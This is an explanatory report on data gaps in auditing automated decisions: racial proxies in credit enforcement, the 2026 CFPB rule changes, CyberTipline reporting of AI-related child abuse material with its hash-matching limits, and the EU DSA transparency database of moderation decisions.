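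*Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (Argyle and Barber, 2024) found that BISG was most likely to misclassify members of minorities as white if they lived in wealthy, highly educated areas. A lender that used BISG to check a premium credit card could therefore miss many of the minority consumers most likely to apply for it.

### The Ally settlement

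The best-known American enforcement case to rely on this proxy was about car loans. Buyers often borrow through the dealer, who passes the application to a lender such as Ally. Ally set a minimum interest rate for each loan based on the borrower's credit, and let dealers add a markup and keep part of the extra interest. Neither the dealer nor Ally recorded the buyer's race.

The CFPB and the Justice Department estimated borrowers' race with BISG and compared the markups. They concluded that Black borrowers had paid 0.29 percentage points more than white borrowers, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 more. In December 2013, Ally agreed to pay $80 million to more than 235,000 borrowers, plus $18 million in penalties, without admitting wrongdoing.

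*Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane 2014), a consultants' study commissioned by a lenders' trade association, disputed the method. It tested the BISG proxy on mortgage applicants, whose race HMDA records, and found that the proxy counted too many people as minorities. It also argued that the gaps in markups shrank once differences between car loans were taken into account. The CFPB had run its own test on mortgage applicants, and defended BISG as more accurate than surname or address alone. Both sides used HMDA because it was one of the few large sources that linked borrowers' addresses with their stated race. But mortgage applicants tend to be richer than people who finance a used car through a dealer, so the proxy's error rates may be different for car loans.

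Counting too many people as minorities is also a different error from exaggerating the gap. If the proxy put white borrowers into the Black group at random, the two groups' average markups would look more alike, but the number of victims, and therefore the compensation, would be too high. The agencies put the probabilities directly into their statistical model, which resembles the regression method in the table, so their estimates could have been too high if dealers in mostly Black neighbourhoods charged everyone more.

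The proxy was least suitable for deciding whom to pay, because each payment depended on a guess about one borrower. An average can be fairly accurate even if many of the individual guesses behind it are wrong. Borrowers with a very high probability of belonging to a minority received payment automatically, while others had to confirm that they were eligible. This was a sensible precaution, but some of the money still went to white borrowers.

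*Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy*, a hostile 2015 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, argued that the CFPB had known about the proxy's errors and had pressured Ally while the company needed regulators' approval to keep parts of its business. In 2018, Congress overturned the CFPB's 2013 guidance on car lending, but not the settlement. Lenders still bring up the episode. According to the CFPB, one industry commenter on the 2026 rule cited the bureau's allegations against car lenders as an example of how agencies can abuse disparate-impact law.

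### New York's Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Other couples reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

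The department had much better data than the couples did. It obtained the bank's underwriting records for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied between the card's launch and the first complaints, reviewed internal documents and interviewed people who had complained. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) concluded that women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results, and it found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could explain the disputed decisions by citing factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

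Regulation B's limits on recording race also apply to sex, so analysts of card applications generally have to estimate applicants' sex, usually from first names. This is easier than estimating race from surnames, so the inquiry was probably more reliable than a similar one about race would have been.

The finding is good evidence that the bank did not set lower limits for women than for men with similar credit files. It doesn't show whether those files were a fair basis for comparison. A woman may have shared her household's money for decades while the mortgage and main credit card were in her husband's name, and a lender that looks at each spouse's file separately will see her as the less experienced borrower. An analysis that adjusts for credit history treats this difference as an explanation for her lower limit, but some of the couples thought it was what made the limits unfair. The department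 noted that women still had unequal access to credit almost fifty years after Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### The small-business data rule

Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires lenders to report data on credit applications from small businesses, including the owners' race, ethnicity and sex. Its stated purposes are to help enforce fair-lending law and to identify the credit needs of small businesses, particularly those owned by women and minorities. As of December 2026, it has not produced a single year of data.

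The CFPB issued its first full rule in March 2023. Lenders sued in Texas, Kentucky and Florida, and the courts suspended the deadlines for those who had joined the cases. The CFPB then postponed the deadlines for everyone else, and replaced most of the requirements on May 1, 2026.

| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A lender must report if, in each of two years, it makes at least | 100 small-business loans | 1,000 small-business loans |
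| Largest yearly revenue of a "small business" | $5 million | $1 million |
| Interest rates and fees | Reported | Dropped |
| Reasons for denial | Reported | Dropped |
| Detailed racial and ethnic categories | Reported | Dropped |
| Farm loans and merchant cash advances | Covered | Excluded |

A merchant cash advance is a lump sum that a business repays from its future sales. Lenders must start collecting the data on January 1, 2028. The higher threshold cuts the number of covered lenders from about 2,500 to about 280, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

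In *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB mainly argues that a new system works better if it starts small. It reasons that small lenders would struggle with a complicated rule and might submit poor data or lend less. It partly blames the 2023 rule's broad scope for the opposition to that rule. It cites HMDA, which grew gradually over fifty years, as a model. The agency may expand the small-business rule once it has learned from the first rounds of data.

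Silver (2026), in *NCRC Analysis of the CFPB’s Section 1071 Rule of 2026*, replies that HMDA grew slowly because computers were primitive in 1975, and that many lenders now have years of experience reporting loan prices. He also uses the CFPB's own figures to question the cost argument. The agency estimated that the 2023 rule would cost lenders $8 to $34 per application, and that the changes would save them only $1 to $8. The total savings, however, are $166 million to $181 million a year, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Most of that presumably comes from lenders that no longer have to report.

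The two sides also disagree about how much lending the data will miss. The CFPB estimates that the lenders still required to report make more than 90% of all small-business loans by banks and credit unions. Silver considers this figure too high, and calculates that the new definition of a small business could remove up to half of the loans from the database. Even if the CFPB is right about the national total, the losses will be uneven. The CFPB estimates that the share of rural bank branches whose lender must report will fall from about two-thirds to a quarter. The data could therefore be adequate for a national study but useless for investigating the only bank in a small town.

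For an audit of lending models, the lost fields matter as much as the lost lenders, because an analyst could compare approval rates for Black-owned and white-owned businesses but not the interest rates they paid. Outsiders had roughly the same limits with HMDA data in the 1990s, before it included prices. Lenders will submit their first year of data by June 2029, and the CFPB then plans another round of rule-making on privacy before it publishes individual records, so Silver expects the public may have to wait until 2030 for even this much.

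Missing data cannot explain these cuts. Lenders know what interest rates they charge, and Regulation B still requires them to give rejected applicants reasons or, in some business cases, to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The CFPB did argue that reporting this information in a standard form was costly, but GAO's summary more revealingly lists lower "reputational risks associated with public analysis" of lending data among the rule's benefits. The law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* similarly says that removing prices and reasons for denial reduces lenders' exposure to fair-lending claims. This evidence favours the political account over the data account. HMDA served here mainly as a precedent for going slowly.

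### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

In the same spring, the CFPB removed the main legal reason for measuring racial gaps in these loans. Since 1977, Regulation B had included a disparate-impact test, the "effects test". A lender whose practice met a legitimate need could still fail the test if a less harmful practice could have met the same need. The new version, in force since July 21, 2026, states that the Act does not provide for such a test. On the CFPB's reading, a neutral criterion is now unlawful only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a group.

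The agency based its argument on the wording of the Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to "the consequences of actions and not just to the mindset of ..." and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase and forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other traits.

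Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, three years before Congress passed the credit law. They also cited a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They added that the Act requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that a committee's report can't override the text of a law, and that the passage on damages may refer to different degrees of intent.

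The strongest argument against the CFPB's position is that the 2015 ruling also applied disparate impact to a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The agency responds that a neighbouring exemption made sense only if that section covered disparate impact, and that the credit law has no similar exemption. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit law, though a higher court later set aside one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed without deciding that such claims are possible. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

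Many commenters argued that disparate-impact claims were particularly important for automated models, because intent is hard to prove. A model trained to predict missed payments has no intent to harm, and its developers may not know which of its variables stand in for race. The CFPB responded that disparate-impact liability could burden the developers and users of AI and discourage models that would expand access to credit. It added that, in any case, Congress had made the choice when it wrote the law.

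The agency cited the text of the Act, constitutional concerns and an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. It did not argue that lenders lacked the data to measure disparate impact. As with the small-business rule, the stated reasons support the political account. The data account better explains why the CFPB's critics had so few figures of their own on credit cards.

### Why lenders might still test their models

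Disparate impact can still create legal risk for lenders. The Fair Housing Act still covers loans secured on homes, and some states apply the disparate-impact principle to other credit. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and reports that New York's regulator has reminded lenders in writing that it may treat a disparate impact as unlawful. A national card issuer that uses one model everywhere therefore has reason to check it against the strictest state's rules.

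The federal rule may not survive either. A judge could allow a disparate-impact claim despite the rule, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law. Borrowers have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender could still be sued in 2031 over a decision made in 2026. The first challenge to the rule is before Judge Beryl Howell in Washington, who earlier ruled against the CFPB's attempt to exempt more lenders from HMDA. The plaintiffs did not ask her to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed the second challenge there in October, according to Rouzer.

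Two of the plaintiffs in the Washington case are companies, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS sells statistical analysis to banks and other clients, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in a law that gives lenders a reason to analyse their models. This is consistent with Merry's "expertise inertia", since people who know how to make a measurement often have a stake in keeping it.

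Some lenders also want to keep testing. Several commenters who supported the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still use proxies to estimate applicants' race. They cited other discrimination laws and their own plans to reach new customers. The CFPB declined, partly because it thought such guidance would be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation. An anonymous commenter predicted that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes. These comments were made before the rule took effect, and nobody has published figures on what lenders have done since.

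There are reasons to expect less testing as well. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the FTC, which enforces the credit law against many nonbank lenders, has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. The OCC has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A mortgage lender would still have its applicants' race on file and could easily run a comparison, but a card issuer has to estimate race first, which creates a document that a plaintiff in New York or New Jersey might later demand.

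Under the old test, a lender that found a racial gap had a reason to look for a second model that predicted missed payments about as well with a smaller gap. The CFPB now warns that lenders who try to eliminate such gaps may end up treating individuals differently because of race, which the credit law does forbid. Neither model would need race as an input, and the lender would apply whichever it chose to every applicant. The CFPB has not explained whether choosing the second model for its smaller gap would count as discrimination, so a cautious lender might prefer not to measure the gap.

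## Child sexual abuse images: matching against known files

US law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse images they know about but not to look for them, so a company can avoid finding images by not looking, just as a card issuer that never estimates its applicants' race will find no racial gap. In other respects, the law created a better reporting system than exists for most online harms. All reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, has run since 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files.

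The CyberTipline predates generative AI (programs that produce text, images or video on request). AI companies now report to it too, and it has become a main source of figures on AI and child abuse.

### How hash matching works

Companies can search for known abuse images without anyone looking at each file. A program calculates a hash, a short code that identifies the file, and compares it with a list of hashes of known illegal images. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to their list. If a file matches, the company can remove and report it.

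The simplest kind of hash changes completely if someone crops the picture or saves it in another format. Companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look alike. The companies have to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, all of which had chosen to use the list. Just over 300 companies sent NCMEC any reports that year.

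### What US law requires

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), an online provider must report apparent child abuse images as soon as reasonably possible after "obtaining actual knowledge" of them. It has no duty to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material. The provider has "sole discretion" over what goes into the report, including the suspect's identity and location and even the image.

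Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly fails to report has faced a fine of up to $850,000, or $1 million for a repeat offence. The same section of the law sets no fine for mistaken or nearly empty reports, and another section generally protects providers from lawsuits over their reporting. A cautious company therefore has good reason to report too much.

Even so, the legal duty, the central recipient and the shared list are advantages. NCMEC can compare companies' reports because it receives all of them, whereas researchers studying New York's hiring law had to search hundreds of websites for audits. NCMEC publishes the names of companies whose reports mostly lack a location. In 2025, it identified more than 53,000 reports as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. US law has no equivalent system for most other content that platforms remove, such as hate speech.

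### AI-related reports since 2023

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. NCMEC does not appear to have published a total for 2026 by early December. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had sent more than 127,000 reports of suspected child exploitation by June 2026, compared with 135,000 in all of 2025.

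The 2025 total covers very different events. Some reports concern training data, the material from which a developer builds a model.

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and typing a prompt | 30,000+ |
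| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a typed prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| AI involved in some way that NCMEC could not determine | 133,000+ |

Finding a known photograph in training data shows that images of a real child's abuse are still circulating, but not that a model has produced anything. Only the 7,000 reports in the third row clearly concern people who made or held AI-generated material. NCMEC adds the next two rows to reach 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it. Most of these are the 145,000 in which someone uploaded an existing abuse file to an AI tool. A company could detect such an upload by hash matching, whether or not the tool produced a new image.

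The rows other than Amazon's add up to about 330,000, which leaves about 70,000 reports unexplained. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), an article on an index by the child-safety institute Childlight, puts the number of reports with too little detail at more than 200,000 rather than 133,000, which would account for the difference.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

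The public did not know what Amazon had been reporting for months, until a Bloomberg investigation explained it in January 2026, republished by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon had scanned training data from outside sources, including the public web, for matches with known abuse images. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

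Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the reports "inactionable". Amazon had provided almost no information about where the files came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online, so NCMEC could not get them removed and police could not look for offenders. Amazon replied that it did not have the details needed for an actionable report because of how it sourced the data. It also said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives.

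In an April 22 letter to the Senate, Amazon (2026) said that human review had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items it reported from training data in 2025 as abuse material. The other 1,093,671 (99.60%) were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports. It gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it had them. Amazon was evidently able to recover at least some of the missing information, which weakens its January explanation.

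NCMEC could not have found these errors by itself. It told Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, that Amazon's reports contained neither the file nor its hash. For the same reason, outsiders cannot use the original reports to check Amazon's review.

A scan can produce this many false positives even if it rarely makes a mistake. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If the number was two billion, the scan wrongly flagged about one item in 1,800, and about one in 457,000 was a confirmed abuse image. False alarms therefore outnumbered real finds by 250 to 1. The data may have contained more abuse images than the 4,376 confirmed, because the scan checked only for known material.

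Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total falls to about 400,000, still six times the 2024 figure of 67,000. But the 2024 figure may be inflated too. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, according to Pfefferkorn. If it marked most of them as AI-related, they made up nearly half of the 2024 figure. If it used the same loose threshold, most of them may also have been false positives.

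### The "Generative AI" checkbox

Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the public confusion to the reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical documentation defined this as content believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked the box for known images in training data, text prompts and uploads of existing files. They could explain why in a free-text field, but were unlikely to do so when filing hundreds of thousands of automated reports.

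In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports from companies in six months, under a headline saying that AI-generated abuse images were "flooding the Internet". But none of the 380,000 reports from Amazon, 78% of the total, involved AI-generated images. A press release for a Senate bill on AI training data repeated the mistake.

Pfefferkorn's correction then went too far. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn wrote that "there never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it were very low in number. That conclusion relied partly on McNulty's remark that other companies' AI-related reports had come in "really, really small volumes". Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) showed that other companies and the public had sent about 400,000 such reports. Many of them do not establish that anyone made a new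 image, but they are too numerous to support Pfefferkorn's conclusion.

The form also leads to undercounting of AI-generated files. Companies have been able to mark individual files as AI-generated since October 2023. They had marked just over 11,000 by the end of 2025, while NCMEC staff had labelled more than 158,000 files received since January 2023. The companies may not have known that a file was synthetic, or may not have checked.

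This case helps compare the data account with the political one. Hardly anyone in politics disputes that child abuse images are a serious harm, so political indifference is a poor explanation for the bad figures. An ambiguous reporting form and a law that leaves the details to companies explain them better. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was at an early stage of a multi-year effort to allow more precise reporting, but that the results would depend on what companies chose to provide. Childlight recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic material.

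### What matching cannot find

A newly generated image has no hash on any list until an analyst has seen the image and added its hash. Other companies can then find copies. Hash matching is therefore more useful against an AI-generated image that circulates among thousands of offenders than against one that a pupil makes of a classmate and shows to ten friends. It also cannot detect a sexual conversation between a chatbot and a child, because there is no known image to match.

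If someone runs an image generator on their own computer, there may be no provider to scan the output or report it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes LoRA, a way of adapting existing models that can produce realistic fakes of a particular child from as few as 20 pictures, in as little as 15 minutes.

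A scan of training data is also a poor test of whether the finished model can produce abuse images. Removing such images from the data spares victims their further circulation and may make the model less able to produce similar ones. But the model may still be able to produce them by combining what it learned from lawful pictures of children and from adult pornography. Testing for this requires examining what the model produces rather than checking its training data against a list of known files.

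The number of reports cannot show which company has the cleanest training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported suspected abuse material in their training data. Anthropic said it had reported none, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. A company may report nothing because its data are clean, because its scan missed material, or because it never scanned.

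### Analysts' counts and children's own reports

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) provides a better measure of newly generated images, because its analysts examine each one and decide whether it is illegal under UK law. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 realistic AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images its analysts recorded. The analysts add such images to the IWF's hash list, so companies that use the list can find copies.

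The analysts also found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before. Images and videos together came to 8,029, up 14%, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). This implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of images fell by roughly a third. But IWF (2026) reports finding more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

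These figures count what analysts found, so they cannot be used to estimate how much exists. AI-generated images are also becoming harder for analysts to recognise. They used to look overly polished, but many are now grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. Often analysts can tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. The count is therefore probably least complete for children analysts have never seen before, which is also a weakness of hash matching.

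Some of those children report the images themselves through Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline that lets under-18s in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked or altered the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software. By the end of June, the IWF had acted on 268 reports of confirmed abuse material that involved suspected fakes, according to ESCB (2026), a British child-safeguarding board.

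Unlike hash matching, Report Remove can reveal a fake that has circulated only within one school, but the child must know about the image and the service and be willing to ask for help. An anonymous survey of pupils would avoid part of this problem, because children could describe what had happened without sending anyone the picture. Police investigations cover fewer cases but can establish who was harmed. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender had direct access to the child.

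### Recent changes to reporting

Congress last made a major change to the duty to report in 2024, with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act). The act added child sex trafficking and online enticement to what companies must report, raised the fines, and made companies preserve reported material for a year instead of 90 days. It added nothing specific to AI, and neither did the later amendments listed in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. One of these, from December 2025, concerns the data that NCMEC passes on to law enforcement, not what companies have to include in their reports.

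The REPORT Act shows that lawmakers can create new records quickly, which supports the political account. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports about child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after the law passed. But according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC found problems with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, and law enforcement could not pursue many of them.

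Reporting on AI has improved through political pressure instead. In April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight companies, including Amazon and xAI. By August, Amazon had people checking matches from the public web before it reported them, and its reports included the files and their web addresses, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). xAI had begun to include the prompts users typed to generate images, where applicable. A prompt can help investigators distinguish an attempt to make a new image from an upload of an old one, but US law does not require companies to supply it.

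The UK government has announced plans to let designated bodies test whether AI models can generate sexual images of children. Testers would measure the models directly, without waiting for an image to circulate. The IWF welcomes the plan but points out that companies have no legal duty to test their models for this before release or to share the results.

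## The European Union's database of content moderation decisions

The European Union keeps a far more detailed public record of content moderation than of most other automated decisions. Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, accounts and product listings to restrict. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, a platform that removes or restricts something a user has posted must tell the user why and send a copy of the explanation, called a statement of reasons, to a public database. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, runs the database and enforces the Act against the largest platforms.

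According to the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 367 platforms submitted 3.8 billion statements over six months of 2026, or about 21 million a day. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The software used for these decisions ranges from hash matching to machine-learning models that score new posts.

Unlike the EEO-1 and HMDA, this database is recent. EU lawmakers designed it with automated moderation in mind and included fields for recording the use of automation. But platforms file a record only when they restrict something, and they also counted restrictions in their earlier reports.

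### How the database grew out of transparency reports

Google published the first transparency report in 2010 to show what governments were asking of it. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a legal study of the Act's audits, describes how platforms used such reports to distance themselves from state surveillance. Public attention turned to the platforms' own moderation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm collected data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. By 2019, major platforms were publishing detailed figures on how they enforced their rules. Germany also passed a law that required platforms to report twice a year. Outsiders could not check any of these figures, and each company used its own categories.

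The DSA kept the reports and added a record of each decision, so researchers could in principle add up the records and compare the sum with the published total. The older habit of counting removals may have influenced the design, but the statement of reasons also helps users understand and challenge decisions against them. When a platform leaves a post up, there is no such user to notify. The database's main gap therefore comes from using a notice meant for individuals as a source of statistics.

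### From upload to record

Suppose a user in Warsaw uploads a video that insults a religious minority. A classifier, a program trained to sort posts, gives the video a high score for hate speech, and the platform removes it within minutes. The platform sends the user a statement explaining which rule the video broke and how to appeal. It then removes any personal data and files a copy of the statement, which might contain the following.

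| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Content removed |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms |
| Category | Illegal or harmful speech |
| Type of content | Video |
| How the platform learned of it | Its own initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully |
| Dates of upload and decision | March 2 and March 2 |
| Where the restriction applies | The whole European Economic Area |
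| Language | Blank |

The language field is blank because it is optional. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) compared the database with the Act's requirements and counted 33 fields about the content and the decision, of which only eight were always mandatory.

The database does not contain the video itself, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, so nobody can use it to check whether the video broke the rule. It also has no field for how many people watched the video. The database cannot track the outcome of appeals, so the record stays the same even if the user appeals and wins, and mistaken removals can't be distinguished from correct ones.

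### Harmful posts and recommendations that leave no record

Now suppose the insult is in slang that the classifier does not recognise. The video stays up and 200,000 people watch it. One of them reports it, but a moderator rejects the report. Because the platform has not restricted the video, it files no statement of reasons.

The viewer's report does enter the platform's published totals. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, compared Instagram's filings under the Act. In its third transparency report, Instagram counted 322,283 notices of allegedly illegal content, to which it responded with 76,084 removals and 1,902 other restrictions. The other three-quarters of the notices may include duplicates, complaints about lawful posts, and complaints about illegal posts that Instagram left up. The totals don't show how many there were of each.

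Outsiders can investigate this gap by reporting posts themselves and tracking how platforms respond. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, examined how platforms handled such reports. Its *Rights without reach* (2025) describes illegal content that stayed online. Removal rates were lowest on YouTube and high on X, formerly Twitter. Such a test can reveal failures that the database misses, but it covers only posts the testers found.

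Recommendations can also do harm when every post complies with the rules. Suppose a 14-year-old girl watches dieting videos to the end, so a video app's software shows her hundreds more, and she develops an eating disorder. None of the videos breaks the law or the app's terms, and the platform restricts none of them, so the database has no record of what happened.

Platforms file a record when they exclude a video from recommendations. In the sample that Kaushal and colleagues studied, such exclusions made up about half of the visibility restrictions that platforms labelled "other". But the database has no record of the videos that a platform's software promoted.

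### Why a rise in removals is hard to interpret

Suppose a platform removes 8,000 posts in January and 12,000 in February. The database would show a 50% rise in removals, which could have at least three causes.

| | Harmful posts uploaded | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Total removed | Harmful posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
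| February, if enforcement improved | 15,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| February, if harm increased | 22,500 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 13,500 |
| February, if errors increased | 15,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 |

In every row, the total follows from the same equation:

removals = (harmful posts × share caught) + harmless posts removed by mistake

The database gives only the total, and an analyst cannot work out three unknown numbers from it. The public might reasonably welcome the first scenario for February and be alarmed by the other two.

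Reviewers could distinguish the three cases by checking random samples of posts. If a million posts stayed up in February, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 harmful posts if enforcement had improved, 135 if harm had increased, and 90 if errors had increased. In a sample of the removed posts, about 17%, 25% or 50% of the removals would be mistakes, respectively. Reviewers cannot draw either sample from the database because it does not include the posts.

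A fall in removals is just as ambiguous. Instagram reported 37.0 million removals in its second transparency report and 12.1 million in its third. Almost all of the drop was in spam removals, which fell from 29.6 million to 5.2 million. There may have been less spam, or Instagram may have blocked more of it before it appeared, or missed more of it. Sekwenz and colleagues found no explanation in the reports.

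### Vague reasons for decisions

In the most detailed early study, *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social networks filed in the first 100 days, from September 25, 2023. For nearly every platform, more than 99% of decisions cited a breach of the platform's own terms rather than the law. Kaushal and colleagues covered only ten days in November 2023 but included marketplaces and app stores. In their 131 million statements, 99.8% of decisions cited the platform's terms.

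Platforms have a practical reason for this, since EU countries have different laws on speech and a single set of house rules saves a company from applying each one. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million statements from the same eight networks over four months and found that 99% of decisions applied across the whole EU or European Economic Area. But the Commission wants to use the database to monitor illegal content, and a platform that removes a criminal threat under its house rules will usually record it as a breach of terms. The number of statements marked "illegal" is therefore a poor guide to how much illegal content platforms removed.

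The explanations add little information. Platforms can use up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts behind a decision, but Facebook and Instagram used only two standard sentences between them, one for content and one for accounts. Many platforms also relied on a category called "scope of platform service", which covers matters as different as nudity, age limits and language requirements. Platforms can add a keyword to be more specific, but YouTube used only "other", which it added to about 83% of its early statements.

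Papaevangelou and Votta wanted to study how automation affected different languages, but could not because none of the eight networks recorded the language of the content. Nobody could tell from these records whether a classifier worked well in German but badly in Maltese, which would be a serious problem for Maltese speakers.

The database does have a label for "synthetic media", which includes AI-generated content. X applied it to 99.8% of its statements in the first 100 days, mostly for pornography. But in its own transparency report, X said the content it acted on was mainly violent speech, abuse and harassment. Using the label to count AI-generated posts would have given an absurd result, much as the "Generative AI" checkbox misled readers of the CyberTipline's figures.

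Vague entries also limited the largest study, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 to find out whether the eight networks had changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections in June. They plotted the daily number of decisions and the delay between posting and moderation, then compared unusual days with the days around them. They found no clear change during the elections. TikTok suspended many accounts on May 10, but its statements were too generic to establish whether the suspensions were related to the elections.

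The exception was LinkedIn, which acted on a batch of comments on September 11 and labelled them as election misinformation. The researchers believe users had posted them between the June elections and the July 18 vote for Commission president. However, they report a delay of about 45 days before LinkedIn acted, which points to late July, after both votes. The label is still good evidence that the comments concerned an election, and LinkedIn could apply it because the category already existed.

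### Conflicting figures on automation

A platform's use of automation is among the facts an AI auditor would most want from the database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the entries on automation with the platforms' own transparency reports and found several contradictions.

X marked both detection and decision-making as fully manual in every case it filed. In its transparency report, however, it reported using automation for 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts. It also reported about two million actions over 54 days but filed only 466,000 statements in 100 days. TikTok's automation rate was higher in the database than in its own report. According to the database, 95% of its removals of content other than advertisements were automatic, compared with 45% in its report for a partly overlapping period.

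In their reports, Facebook and Instagram described most of their removals as automatic, but in the database they marked none of their decisions as fully automated. Meta, which owns both, employs people to check the accuracy of its systems and may have counted the decisions as "partially" automated for that reason. The researchers disagreed, because no person takes part in the removal itself. Both readings are possible, so the companies' figures will not be comparable until the Commission defines what counts as human involvement.

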